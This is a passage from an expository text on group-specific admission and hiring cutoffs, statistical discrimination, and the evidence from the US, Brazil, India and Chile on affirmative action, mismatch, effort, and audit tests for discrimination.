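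The assumption that colleges teach nothing is false, but if college raises everyone's type by the same amount, employers still ask B for the extra 0.125. The gap in required grades can disappear if college raises the type of B's students more. Under a common cutoff, an additional 0.16 for B's students is enough for the employer who requires 1.2 to ask both groups for the same grade. This is about the gap in average type between admitted students from A and B. Unlike the higher cutoff for B, extra teaching closes the gap in required grades without turning anyone away, although a college may need to target it by students' preparation instead of their group.

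Kannan and colleagues add that representing a person's talent as a single, stable type is an enormous simplification, because employers value several kinds of talent and what they value changes.

### Do employers reason this way?

The employer in the model uses group averages correctly, but a US employer that required higher grades from Black graduates than from white graduates would be breaking employment law. If employers obey the law and require the same grade from everyone, a common cutoff achieves both goals exactly. The problem that Kannan and colleagues identify comes entirely from employers using group information, so enforcing employment law could do more than any adjustment to admissions.

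The employer would lose little by complying in the running example. The B graduates with grades between 1.18 and 1.31 have expected types between 1.13 and 1.20, at most 0.07 below the requirement. Hiring them would raise the number of hires per 500 B applicants from 17 or 18 to about 20. But a recruiter can favor a group without a written rule, and if the incentive to do so remains, enforcement has to work against it.

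Experiments suggest that evaluators use group information, often inaccurately. In *The Dynamics of Discrimination* (2019), the economists Aislinn Bohren, Alex Imas and Michael Rosenberg ran a field experiment on a large online platform where users rate each other's posts. They assigned posts to accounts that appeared to belong to men or women and had different track records. Women's posts received worse ratings than men's when the accounts had no track record, but better ratings when the accounts had a history of good ratings.

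Evaluators with correct beliefs and no prejudice shouldn't produce this reversal. Bohren and colleagues attribute it to biased beliefs. Some evaluators underestimate women, and others who know this conclude that a woman with good ratings must be especially able. Kannan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as evidence that evaluators give extra credit to people who have succeeded despite bias. The employer who asks B for a grade of 0.87 in the example above also gives this extra credit. But the experiment concerns online posts, and recruiters who see one application may learn much less about a person's past obstacles.

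In a separate paper on inaccurate statistical discrimination, Bohren, Imas, Kareem Haggag and Devin Pope show that wrong beliefs are easy to mistake for prejudice. If employers treat groups more differently than the true averages justify, a researcher may conclude that the employers dislike one group when they have only misjudged its average. Bohren and her coauthors found that few economic studies of discrimination considered this possibility. The distinction matters for policy because accurate information can correct a wrong belief but not a dislike.

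Employers may also fail to account for the college's cutoff. In *Inflated Applicants* (2013), Samuel Swift, Don Moore and colleagues found that experienced professionals favored candidates from colleges that graded generously, and didn't discount the grades enough for how easy they were to earn. If employers make a similar mistake about admissions and ignore cutoffs, the employer who requires 1.2 asks for grades of 1.5 from A and about 1.63 from B whatever the college does, so the college can't use cutoffs to influence that employer's inferences.

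An employer's wrong beliefs about a group can last because it learns only about the people it hires. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models firms that start with little data on a minority group. They underestimate its members' skill, hire few of them, and so never collect the data that would correct the estimate. In this model, requiring firms to interview minority candidates breaks the cycle, and the best policy is to end the requirement once firms have learned enough.

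Laboratory evidence is less encouraging about temporary rules. Ahrash Dianat, Federico Echenique and Leeat Yariv (2022) induced statistical discrimination in simple markets where participants acted as firms and workers, then paid the firms a subsidy for hiring workers from the disadvantaged group. Discrimination almost disappeared while the subsidy lasted. Hiring mostly returned to its earlier pattern afterward, although the effects of longer subsidies lasted somewhat longer. Participants' beliefs were slow to change. Discrimination in the experiment came from self-fulfilling expectations rather than the shortage of data assumed in the model, so a temporary rule could still work where employers lack experience with a group.

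### A shortlist followed by a closer look

Many selections have a second stage that is more accurate than the first. For example, an employer might shortlist people on their résumés and then interview them. Emelianov and colleagues extended their 2020 model, in which the groups differ only in how noisy their scores are, to two-stage selection. In the extended model, the second stage reveals true quality, so the employer takes the best people on the shortlist and doesn't need group averages.

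They compare shortlisting at equal rates across groups with shortlisting the highest raw scores, judging each by the quality of the people finally chosen. They prove that equal rates improve quality if the shortlist is barely longer than the number of final places, which makes the process almost a single selection. Equal rates also help if the shortlist includes more than half of the applicants. Between these cases, they can lower quality slightly. In one simulation with final places for 10 percent of applicants, equal rates raised quality when the shortlist covered less than about 20 percent of applicants and lowered it slightly between 20 and 50 percent. Across their simulations, the gain reached 40 percent and the loss never exceeded 2 percent.

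They also tested this on the Indian engineering exam data, with artificial noise added as before and final places for 2 percent of candidates. Shortlisting each group at the same rate raised the quality of the final selection by up to 20 percent. The benefit shrank as the shortlist grew, because a long shortlist includes enough excellent candidates however the employer draws it up.

Equal shortlisting can widen the final gap between the groups, however. Suppose, as an extreme case, that first-stage scores measure A perfectly and are pure noise for B. The groups are equally large, and there are final places for 10 percent of all applicants. If the employer shortlists 30 percent of each group, it gets A's best 30 percent and a random 30 percent of B. Choosing the best people from this list gives places to 15.4 percent of A and 4.6 percent of B. If ranking by raw score instead shortlisted 20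 percent of A and 40 percent of B, whose scores are more spread out, the final shares would be 14.3 and 5.7 percent. B needs a larger share of the shortlist because the first stage is worse at identifying its best members.

A regulator who checks only the shortlist would prefer the first procedure, and one who checks only the final hires would prefer the second. In earlier work on this conflict, Emelianov and colleagues found that requiring equal rates at every stage, instead of only at the end, causes a limited loss of quality, which is smaller when the decision maker learns applicants' groups later in the process.

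### Applying to several colleges

Most applicants apply to more than one college or employer, and their rejections may be correlated. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination in Stable Matchings*, study two colleges that each score every applicant. At each college, both groups have the same distribution of scores, but the two colleges' scores agree more closely for one group, for instance because both can judge its members accurately. They assign places so that no student and college would both prefer each other to what they got.

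Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The groups are equally large, half of each group prefers each college, and the two colleges together have places for 66 percent of the students. Both cutoffs then fall at the median score.

| | First choice | Second choice | No place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (correlation 0.8) | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Group B (correlation 0.2) | 50% | 22% | 28% |

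Each college admits half of the applicants in each group who put it first, so neither appears to disadvantage a group. But A's applicants are much more likely than the other group's to be rejected by both, because the colleges' scores agree more closely for A. The more closely the scores agree, the less chance an applicant rejected by one college has at the other. Here the group that colleges judge less accurately does better, contrary to the usual expectation.

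Judging B more accurately would help the applicants as a whole but hurt B. If B's correlation rose to 0.8, fewer people would get in through a second chance, so the colleges would have to lower their cutoffs to fill their places. The share of students who get their first choice would rise from 50 to 56 percent in both groups. The share without a place would fall from 40 to 34 percent in A and rise from 28 to 34 percent in B.

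*Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets*, the later version of this work, extends the result beyond bell curves and two colleges, although for more than two colleges it proves the full result only when the colleges are similar in certain ways. One example is Chile's school choice system, which gives siblings of a school's current students priority at that school. In 2023, 21.3 percent of economically disadvantaged students had this priority, compared with 15.6 percent of others. Besides directly helping these disadvantaged students, the priority makes schools' rankings of disadvantaged students agree less, because it usually applies at a single school.

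Shared algorithms have the opposite effect. If many colleges or employers score applicants with the same software, their rankings agree closely, and an applicant whom the software underrates will be rejected everywhere. In the model, a group is worse off if the software makes decision makers agree more about its members than about everyone else. A college that checks its own selection rates could miss this disadvantage, because it shows up only in the number of people who have no place anywhere.

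## What happened after institutions changed their cutoffs

The earlier calculations show who gains or loses a seat when a cutoff changes, but not how those students do afterwards or whether younger students work more or less once they know the new rule. Brazil, India and the United States have all introduced or removed group-specific cutoffs on a large scale, and economists have followed the students for years.

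### American colleges since 2024

The class entering in fall 2024 was the first that American colleges admitted after the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions. *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) linked the test records of 12.6 million students who finished high school between 2021 and 2024 to the colleges they entered. Among college-goers from underrepresented minorities who scored 1500 on the SAT, 25.6 percent entered an Ivy-Plus college in 2023 and 18.8 percent in 2024. Other students with the same scores went to much the same colleges as before. In the year before the ruling took effect, the two groups' enrollment patterns had changed by almost identical amounts.

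Black students were affected most. At a score of 1400, the share entering an Ivy-Plus college fell by 5.1 percentage points among Black students and 1.5 points among Hispanic students. The 65 colleges that had admitted under a quarter of their applicants enrolled about 74,100 of the students in the data, including about 2,800 fewer minority students than before. Most of those 2,800 students went to less selective colleges instead. Minority students' destinations became more like those of other students with the same scores, as expected if colleges were moving towards a common cutoff.

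A botched new federal financial aid form disrupted the same admissions year. To separate its effects from those of the rule change, Bloem and colleagues compared the colleges that had to change their rules with colleges that did not, mostly public ones in nine states with older bans. Compared with that group, the minority share of entering students at highly selective colleges fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, a drop of about 18 percent. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the fall, because the colleges with older bans enrolled some of the students who missed out elsewhere. The data cover only enrollment, so we can't tell whether colleges rejected more minority applicants or fewer applied.

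Figures for later classes come from individual colleges. Muir (2026) reports in *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises* that Black students made up 18 percent of Harvard's entering class in 2023 and that their share has fallen every year since. The share has risen at some other colleges.

| Black share of entering class | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 14% | 11.5% | 9.3% |
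| Yale | 14% | 12% | 10% |
| Princeton | | 5% | 8.4% |
| Duke | | 7% | 5% |
| Amherst | 3% | | 9% |

Yale's 2024 figure is from *Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale* (Cane, 2026), which gives Princeton's latest share as 8.9 percent. The last two rows are from two 2026 articles in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University* and *Black First-Year Enrollments Are Up at Amherst College*.

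Colleges calculate these percentages differently, so comparing columns is safer than comparing rows. Since 2024 Harvard has left students who don't state their race out of its percentages. They were 9 percent of the 2026 class, and including them would lower the Black share to about 8.5 percent. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that the share of college students not stating their race rose by about 2 percentage points after the ruling. If minority students account for most of that rise, the true drops are smaller than reported. Harvard also brought back its test requirement for the class that entered in 2025, so its later drops may reflect both the ruling and the test requirement.

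An Associated Press survey of 20 selective colleges, quoted in Political Wire's *Black Enrollment Is Down at Selective Colleges* (2026), found that Black students' share of new students had dropped below its 2023 level at almost all of them, to as little as 2 percent on some campuses. Progressive Policy Institute's *The Rise of Economic Affirmative Action* (2026) stresses that forecasts had been much worse. Before the ruling, more than 30 liberal arts colleges warned that Black students might fall to 2.1 percent of new undergraduates across selective institutions as a whole, but that hasn't happened.

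The same report credits new income-based preferences, but the national data show little sign of them. Bloem and colleagues estimate that, among students scoring 1400 or more, Ivy-Plus colleges enrolled about 450 fewer minority students and about 120 more students from lower-income neighborhoods who were outside the minority groups. Snider (2026), in *The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision*, also compares colleges by selectivity and by earlier state bans, and finds that the share of students receiving Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students, fell too. This is hard to reconcile with a strong shift to income preferences, especially since the government had just widened eligibility for the grants.

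### California after Proposition 209

It will take a decade or more to see how the 2023 ruling affected students' careers, but California's ban is old enough to study. Proposition 209 ended racial preferences at the University of California starting with the class of 1998. In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (2022), Zachary Bleemer followed everyone who applied between 1994 and 2002 into their thirties. He compared the change in minority applicants' outcomes with the change for white and Asian applicants who had similar academic records.

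After the ban, minority applicants enrolled at less selective colleges and were less likely to finish a degree, especially those with weaker records. Their average wages also fell, mainly among Hispanic applicants. The ban discouraged thousands of qualified minority students from applying. Additional estimates suggest that the white and Asian applicants who took the vacated places gained less than the minority applicants lost.

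White and Asian applicants are an imperfect comparison group because the ban also changed their chances of admission. Any benefit to them widens the measured difference without making minority applicants worse off. The wage records also cover only jobs in California.

The size of the wage effect is a little puzzling. *The direct and spillover effects of large-scale affirmative action* (Machado, Reyes and Riehl, 2023) cites Bleemer's estimates that minority applicants' enrollment at selective campuses fell by eight percentage points and their average earnings by about 5 percent. If the whole earnings loss fell on those eight in a hundred applicants, attending a selective campus would have had to raise their pay by about 87 percent. The ban probably hurt other applicants too, such as those who attended one selective campus instead of a slightly more selective one, and part of the fall in earnings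 may have another cause.

### Brazil's reserved seats

Brazil's quota for public school students at federal universities reached its full size in 2016. *Affirmative Action in Centralized College Admissions Systems* (Barahona, Dobbin and Otero, 2023) covers about 2.2 million applicants from that year. Public school students averaged 83 points lower on the national exam, or 1.1 standard deviations. The cutoffs for reserved seats were about 41 points below those for open seats.

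Applicants who just clear one of a program's cutoffs are almost identical to those who just miss it, so the two groups can be compared. Barahona and colleagues used applicants within 20 points of a cutoff to estimate the effect of attending the program, separately for the two kinds of seat.

| Effect of attending, four years later | Reserved seat | Open seat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in any college | +7.6 points | +1.2 points |
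| Average entrance score of students in the same program | +29 points | +1 point |

The estimated effects for open seats are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Applicants who narrowly miss an open seat generally find another good program. Among applicants who didn't enter a federal university, 42 percent of those ineligible for the quota enrolled at a private college, compared with 28 percent of those eligible. The ineligible applicants also chose more expensive and better-rated programs. Dropout rates at federal universities did not rise after the law, although the share of public school students in the most selective tenth of programs rose from 33 to 51 percent.

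Applicants near a cutoff are only some of those affected, so the study also simulates admissions in the state of Minas Gerais with and without the quota. It projects that lifetime earnings rise by 1.02 percent for the average eligible student and fall by 1.34 percent for the average ineligible one. Because eligible students are far more numerous, the gains and losses nearly cancel, and the overall loss is 0.014 percent. The projections rely on the earnings of older graduates, since the students of 2016 had barely started work, and assume that quotas don't change what a degree is worth.

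That last assumption may be wrong. Machado and colleagues studied Rio de Janeiro State University, which has reserved 45 percent of its places for low-income applicants, mostly Black or from public schools, since 2004. The gap there was much larger. The last person admitted under the quota typically scored 1.5 standard deviations below the last one admitted without it. Applicants who just cleared a quota cutoff and enrolled earned 14 percent more per hour early in their careers than those who just missed. They were no more likely to get a degree, but they more often found jobs at well-paying firms where the university's alumni worked. The gain seems to have faded later in their careers, though those estimates are imprecise.

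The university's best students were worse off under the quota, even though they would have been admitted under either system. In programs where quota students filled most of the reserved places, top students' wages fell by 14 percent relative to programs where many of those places went unfilled. They also did worse on a national exit exam and were less likely to join well-paying firms. Highly ranked minority students, whom the quota was meant to help, were also worse off and might have done better with a smaller quota.

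This comparison assumes that pay would otherwise have moved in parallel in both kinds of program, but the programs were quite different. Law and medicine filled their quotas, while teaching and mathematics often did not, so anything else that held back pay in the prestigious professions would look like an effect of the quota. The exit exam results point the same way, though, and an unrelated change in the job market wouldn't affect them. *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* (2023), a survey of the Brazilian research, reports no evidence of harm to other students. If the Rio result holds up, it matters a great deal, because all the estimates that weigh winners against losers count only the students who gained or lost a place.

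### India's caste-specific cutoffs

The gap between cutoffs was even larger at India's engineering colleges. Marianne Bertrand, Rema Hanna and Sendhil Mullainathan (2010) studied 1996 admissions in one state, where upper-caste applicants needed about 480 points out of 900 and Scheduled Caste applicants about 180. They surveyed applicants' households roughly a decade later. Lower-caste applicants who narrowly got in earned considerably more than those who narrowly didn't, despite having much lower scores than upper-caste entrants. They also came from poorer families than the upper-caste applicants they displaced, which is evidence against the common complaint that caste quotas help only the well-off.

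However, admission seems to have raised the marginal upper-caste applicant's earnings by nearly twice as much. Fewer of the lower-caste entrants ended up in engineering or other technical jobs. On these estimates, the quota moved income to poorer families but reduced total income, whereas in Brazil the total hardly changed. The survey was small, so the earnings estimates are rough and the nearly twofold difference is only suggestive.

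Surendrakumar Bagde, Dennis Epple and Lowell Taylor (2016) had far more data, from over 200 engineering colleges with the same quotas for disadvantaged castes and for women. They found that the quotas raised college attendance among the targeted students, particularly at better colleges, and saw no sign that students did worse academically as a result. They didn't follow the students into work, so their results can't settle the disagreement about earnings.

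### Does a lower cutoff hurt the students it admits?

The *mismatch hypothesis* is that students admitted below the usual cutoff do worse than they would have done at a less selective college. If these students get lower grades than their classmates, that does not prove mismatch, because students admitted under a lower cutoff usually have lower types on average, as in the running example. They would get lower grades even if the college were the best place for them.

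Richard Sander (2004) made the best-known case for mismatch, the claim that racial preferences can hurt students by placing them in schools where they are underprepared. Black students at American law schools were concentrated near the bottom of their classes and failed the bar exam more often than white students with similar entry qualifications. Sander attributed much of this to mismatch and estimated that ending racial preferences would produce about 8 percent more Black lawyers. Jesse Rothstein and Albert Yoon (2008) found no mismatch among Black students with moderate or strong qualifications. They couldn't rule it out among the weakest, because few of those students would have been admitted to any law school without preferences, which leaves little to compare them with.

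Better evidence comes from science degrees. Peter Arcidiacono, Esteban Aucejo and Joseph Hotz (2016) studied students who entered the University of California before Proposition 209 took effect. They estimated that less prepared minority students at the most selective campuses would have been more likely to finish a science degree at a less selective one. This is plausible because science courses build on one another, and a student who falls behind in the first can't easily recover. But Bleemer found that after Proposition 209 moved such students to less selective campuses, their performance in science courses was unchanged and fewer of them earned science degrees. I think his result is more credible because he could use a change in the rules, while the earlier study had to model why similar students chose different campuses.

 

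Chile's PACE program guarantees places at selective colleges to the top 15 percent of graduates from disadvantaged schools. *How Far Can Inclusion Go?* finds that the average targeted student did better in the labor market, but that students who only just qualified dropped out more often. In Brazil and India, students just above the lower cutoff gained, although the mismatch hypothesis predicts that they would be harmed first. So the evidence is against mismatch as a general effect of lower cutoffs. Mismatch may still occur in particular subjects, or where a college admits students with much lower scores and offers little support.

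### Why a lower cutoff can raise or lower effort

All these studies take applicants' preparation as given. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993) asked whether a quota would change it, and so eventually make itself unnecessary. In their model, employers give a good job to anyone whose noisy test result clears a standard. Before the test, each worker decides whether to pay a cost to become qualified, and pays it if

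cost < value of the job × (chance of passing if qualified − chance of passing if unqualified)

The difference in brackets is small when the standard is so low that nearly everyone passes or so high that nearly everyone fails. Two groups with identical abilities can therefore end up in different positions. If employers believe that few members of B are qualified, they set a high standard for B, so few members of B find it worth becoming qualified, and the belief turns out to be correct.

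A quota that requires equal hiring rates can break this cycle by giving B's workers a realistic chance of being hired. But employers who still think B is mostly unqualified may fill the quota by holding B to a very low standard. Members of B can then get the job without preparing, so fewer of them prepare, and employers keep believing that B is mostly unqualified. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronizing.

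The running example shows how different applicants would respond. Suppose an applicant can raise their type by 0.5 through extra work. The table shows how many percentage points this would add to their chance of admission under the common cutoff and under the cutoffs that equalize selection rates.

| Type before the extra work | Common cutoff of 1 | B's cutoff of 0.72 | A's cutoff of 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
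| 0 | 14 | 26 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 38 | 26 |
| 1 | 34 | 23 | 38 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 5 | 23 |

Lowering B's cutoff gives B's applicants more reason to work if their type is below about 0.6, and less if it is higher. About 87 percent of B is below that point, though many are so far below it that extra work hardly matters under either cutoff. In A, the weaker applicants may give up, while the stronger ones have to work harder.

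Vitalii Emelianov, Nicolas Gast and Patrick Loiseau (2022) added a choice of effort to their model of groups whose scores are unequally noisy. Candidates compete for a limited number of places by choosing how hard to work, and the decision maker picks those with the highest estimated quality. If effort is harder for one group than the other, that difference determines which group is under-represented, regardless of the difference in noise. Equal selection rates can then raise the quality of the people selected, even though the decision maker was already using the best estimates. This was impossible when candidates' quality was fixed. It can happen here because candidates compete only within their own group, so people who would have given up against better-placed rivals have a reason to try.

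### When selection itself changes later scores

Lydia Liu and colleagues (2018) instead considered how the decision changes the person selected, using lending as their example. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. A bank that lends to more people in a disadvantaged group can therefore raise the group's average score if most of the extra borrowers repay, or lower it if too many default.

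The same reasoning applies to a college if finishing a degree improves a student's prospects and dropping out damages them. Suppose that students finish if their type is at least 0, that finishing raises a student's later score by 1, and that dropping out lowers it by 2. Admission then helps, on average, anyone with at least a two-thirds chance of finishing. Applicants from B have that chance if they score 0.37 or more.

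Lowering B's cutoff from 1 to 0.72 would therefore raise B's average later score, since an applicant who scores 0.72 has an 86 percent chance of finishing. The average would keep rising until the cutoff reached 0.37, then start to fall. Below a cutoff of about −0.28, the group would be worse off than if the college had admitted none of its members. The common cutoff of −0.84 that satisfied the four-fifths rule in an earlier section is well below that point, and about half of the students it admitted from B would drop out. Liu and colleagues proved that either equal selection rates or equal opportunity can have any of these effects on a group, depending on its score distribution. In this model, mismatch happens to students admitted with scores below the break-even score.

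*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) builds on this model by requiring that the two groups' average scores differ by no more than a set amount after the decisions take effect. The *price of fairness* is the share of profit the decision maker loses to this requirement in the worst case.

In a single round, the price approaches 100 percent as the permitted difference shrinks to zero. Jabbari and Wang show that this can happen even when the groups start with almost identical distributions. Over many rounds, simple policies keep the price low by selecting people who are likely to improve, even if this loses money at first. In the college example, suppose a dropout costs the college four times what a graduate brings in. To break even, the college needs an applicant to have at least an 80 percent chance of graduating, which for group B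 means a score of at least 0.60. Applicants from B who score between 0.37 and 0.60 would lose the college money on average but would benefit from admission. Jabbari and Wang call such people investment candidates.

The long-run result fits lending better than admissions, because a bank sees the same borrower again with a better score and earns back what it spent, while a college admits a student only once. The college's investment would narrow the gap among later applicants only if it also benefited the admitted students' children, siblings or schools, and neither paper models that. Scores in the 2026 model also have a maximum, which limits how far the leading group can pull ahead.

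### What later applicants did

Changes in students' effort have been easier to measure than responses that span generations. In 2003 the Supreme Court again allowed race-conscious admissions in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where a lower court had banned them in 1996. *Affirmative Action and Pre-College Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2020) compares SAT scores in these states with scores elsewhere. It also uses Texas school records to compare Black and Hispanic students with white students before and after the change.

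The racial gap narrowed by 5 percent in math SAT scores, 18 percent in school grades and 8 percent in attendance. Black and Hispanic students reported spending 10 percent more time on homework. The SAT gap narrowed even though white students' scores also rose slightly. The gains were concentrated among students who had scored in the top half of the sixth-grade test distribution, for whom a selective college was within reach. Akhtari and colleagues found no group of minority students who worked less.

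This result fits the table's prediction for applicants a little below the cutoff, but Texas is a weak test of the worry that racial preferences reduce the strongest applicants' incentive to work. The top-tenth plan already guaranteed those applicants a place, whatever their race, so restoring preferences could hardly reduce that incentive.

The effect on scores was also small compared with the gap. If B's average in the running example rose by 5 percent of the gap, from −0.5 to −0.475, B's selection rate under the common cutoff would rise from 9.0 to 9.4 percent, compared with nearly 14 percent if both groups were selected at equal rates. The extra effort is therefore unlikely to close the gap and let a college that lowers B's cutoff return to a common cutoff soon.

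Results elsewhere vary. Akhtari and colleagues cite one study that found little change in SAT scores and grades after California's ban, and another that found minority students studied less and scored worse after the bans in California and Texas. They also cite research finding that quotas in India increased schooling and that one quota in Brazil reduced effort. In Chile, the PACE program reduced preparation because students overestimated their class rank and thought their guaranteed place was safer than it was. *Redistribution without distortion* (Estevan, Gall and Morin, 2017) found that bonus points for public school applicants at the Brazilian university UNICAMP changed who got in but had little effect on how applicants prepared.

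The broadest evidence is from Brazil's national law. *Shifting Pathways* (Mello, Melo and Santos, 2026) follows students at 5,830 high schools and compares towns where the law greatly increased the share of reserved federal places with towns where universities already had large quotas. In the first group of towns, public school students became 2.7 percent more likely to finish high school and 5.1 percent more likely to take the national entrance exam. Private school students, who can't use the quota, became 2.6 percent less likely to take the exam. Their enrollment fell by 7.3 percent at federal universities but rose enough at private colleges to offset the drop, and 4 percent more of them graduated on time.

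The design compares large increases with small ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of having quotas versus having none. It also records whether students sat the exam and enrolled, but provides little evidence of how hard they studied. Mello and colleagues included no students who started high school after 2012 because some families responded to the law by moving their children from private to public high schools. A quota based on the type of school students attend changes who attends those schools, which also changes the group's score distribution.

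## Testing from outside whether groups faced the same cutoff

If a college admits on one score alone, an auditor who has every applicant's score and admission decision can find the lowest admitted score in each group. New York's specialized high schools are about that easy to check. Most selective colleges also weigh essays, interviews and grades, and outsiders often see only rates and averages. The auditor then has to infer the cutoff from who got in, and the two obvious ways to do this can give opposite answers.

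### Two simple tests that disagree

The *benchmark test* compares admission rates. In the running example, the college admits 18.6 percent of A's applicants and 9.0 percent of B's, so it seems to hold B to a higher standard.

Gary Becker's *outcome test* compares how good the people admitted from each group turn out to be. If a college made it harder for B's applicants to get in, those it admitted from B should be better on average than those from A. In the example, everyone faced a cutoff of 1, but admitted students average 1.61 on the test in A and 1.52 in B, and their average types are 1.29 and 1.11. The outcome test would therefore wrongly suggest that the college held B to a lower standard.

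Both tests fail because of infra-marginality. Only applicants near a cutoff show where it is, and admission rates and averages depend mostly on everyone else. A has more applicants far above the cutoff, which raises both its admission rate and the average of those admitted. An auditor can therefore accuse the same college of bias against B by comparing admission rates, or against A by comparing averages.

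### How much a common cutoff can explain

A college accused of using two cutoffs can attribute only a limited gap between the admitted groups' average scores to differences among its applicants. Under a common score cutoff of 1, every admitted B student scores at least 1, so the admitted A average can exceed the admitted B average by at most 0.61, the A average's distance above the cutoff. The actual gap is 0.09. The admitted groups' scores overlap almost completely, and only about 47 percent of admitted A students score above the admitted B average. About 57 percent score at or above the admitted B median, which is lower than the average because a few very high scores pull the average up.

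These shares grow slowly as the gap between the groups' averages widens. If B's applicants averaged a full standard deviation below A's, instead of 0.45, about 64 percent of admitted A students would reach the B median. For that share to reach 93 percent, half of B's admitted students would have to score within 0.06 standard deviations of the cutoff. With normal distributions, the two groups' applicant averages would then have to differ by about 13 standard deviations, far more than on any real test.

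If nearly all of one group's admitted students outscore the typical admitted student from the other group, the college didn't apply the same score cutoff to both groups. It may still have held both to the same standard, based on more than the score.

### Comparing applicants with equal credentials

The auditor can next compare the admission chances of applicants with the same scores and grades. This removes infra-marginality in the measured credentials, but anything the college saw and the auditor didn't can still bias the comparison.

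Suppose a college adds an essay rating to each applicant's test score and admits everyone whose total is 2 or more. Ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and they average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. An applicant with a test score of 0 then gets in 2.3 percent of the time if from A and 6.7 percent of the time if from B. The odds of admission (the chance of getting in divided by the chance of rejection) are about three times as high for the applicant from B, although both groups needed the same total.

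The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose the college uses only the test and the auditor has only high school grades, which are as noisy as the test. Among applicants with a grade of 1, the college admits 38 percent from A and 33 percent from B. The college looks biased against B because B's applicants with that grade have slightly lower types on average, and so slightly lower scores.

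Adding more variables doesn't always help, because some of them, such as the college's own ratings, may reflect the bias the auditor is looking for. At the Harvard trial that led to the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, the two sides' economists disagreed over the "personal rating" that admissions staff gave each applicant, on which Asian American applicants did worse. Peter Arcidiacono, for the plaintiffs, left it out of his main model because he thought race had influenced it. David Card, for Harvard, included it, and the estimated penalty for Asian American applicants shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Who was right depended on why the ratings differed, which the data couldn't show.

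### A Texas medical school before the ruling

*Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (Puelz, 2026) applied this kind of comparison to 11,242 applications to Texas Tech's medical school in the 2021 and 2022 cycles, when colleges could still legally consider race. The school admitted 5.4 percent overall, with rates of 6.5 percent for white applicants, 5.2 percent for Asian applicants, 4.4 percent for Hispanic applicants and 3.0 percent for Black applicants.

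Puelz then averaged each applicant's grades, science grades and score on the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) into an academic index and sorted applicants into tenths. MCAT scores run from 472 to 528, so they dominate the average unless Puelz rescaled them first, and he doesn't mention doing so. Within a tenth, the school often admitted Black and Hispanic applicants at higher rates than the others. In the seventh tenth, it admitted 14.9 percent of Black applicants, 7.5 percent of white applicants and 3.3 percent of Asian applicants, but the figure for Black applicants represents only 7 of 47 people.

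His fullest regression includes scores, grades, sex and a situational judgment test. The table gives each group's odds of admission relative to white applicants with the same measured credentials, with 95 percent ranges calculated from his standard errors.

| Group | Odds relative to white applicants | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.35 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| Hispanic | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Asian | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

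Puelz concludes that the school preferred Black and Hispanic applicants to similar white and Asian applicants. His estimates support a preference over Asian applicants, but the difference from white applicants could be due to chance. The clearest result is that Asian applicants did worse than everyone else. When he removes all the race effects from the model, Asian admissions rise from 134 to 189 and white admissions fall from 233 to 211.

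The model also leaves out interviews, essays, recommendations and state residence. Puelz had no data on these, and any of them could differ between groups. Above a certain level, something other than grades and scores decided most cases. Among white applicants, the admission rate was between 5.7 and 9.3 percent in every tenth from the fourth to the ninth, with no clear trend, and even in the top tenth the school rejected 87 percent.

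### Outcomes at the margin

An auditor who can't see all of the applicants' credentials, such as essays and interviews, can look at how admitted students perform later. If the college uses everything it knows to predict performance and holds everyone to one standard, students who were barely admitted should do equally well whatever their group.

The first difficulty is finding the marginal applicants. With a published cutoff, they are the people just above it, as in the Brazilian studies. Where readers use judgment, an auditor can compare strict and lenient readers. If applications are assigned to readers at random, the marginal applicants are those a lenient reader would admit and a strict one would reject. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2018) applied this method to bail decisions in Miami and Philadelphia and found bias against Black defendants.

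The second difficulty is that few applicants score just above the cutoff. With 500 applicants from each group in the running example, only about 12 from A and 7 from B score within 0.1 above it. If later performance is type plus luck with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two groups' average performance has a standard error of about 0.5. With one admission round a year, a college would need more than a century of data to detect a difference of 0.1.

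Students who scored exactly 1 have an average type of 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B, and an auditor with enough data would detect this difference. The auditor would report that the college holds B to a lower standard, while the college could truthfully answer that it never looked at anyone's group. So the auditor first has to say whether the college should have applied one cutoff to scores or to expected performance.

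### The threshold test

Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel proposed the *threshold test* in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2017). It estimates the cutoff from the benchmark and outcome figures together, without finding marginal people.

Suppose an auditor knows that the college admitted 9.0 percent of B's applicants and that those students' average type, judged from later performance, is 1.11. The auditor assumes that the college's estimates of type follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.89 in each group. A rate of 9.0 percent puts the cutoff 1.34 standard deviations above B's mean, and the average admitted student 1.81 above it. So

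B's mean = 1.11 − 1.81 × 0.89 = −0.5

B's cutoff = −0.5 + 1.34 × 0.89 = 0.7

The same steps give a cutoff of 0.8 for A. These cutoffs are the marginal applicants' estimated types from the previous paragraphs, and the auditor has recovered them from two summary figures per group.

The test can give the wrong answer if the auditor assumes the wrong spread of types. Suppose B's types have a standard deviation of 1.2 but the auditor still assumes 1. B's true cutoff in terms of estimated type is then 0.78, slightly below A's, but the auditor would calculate 0.88 and wrongly accuse the college of holding B to a higher standard.

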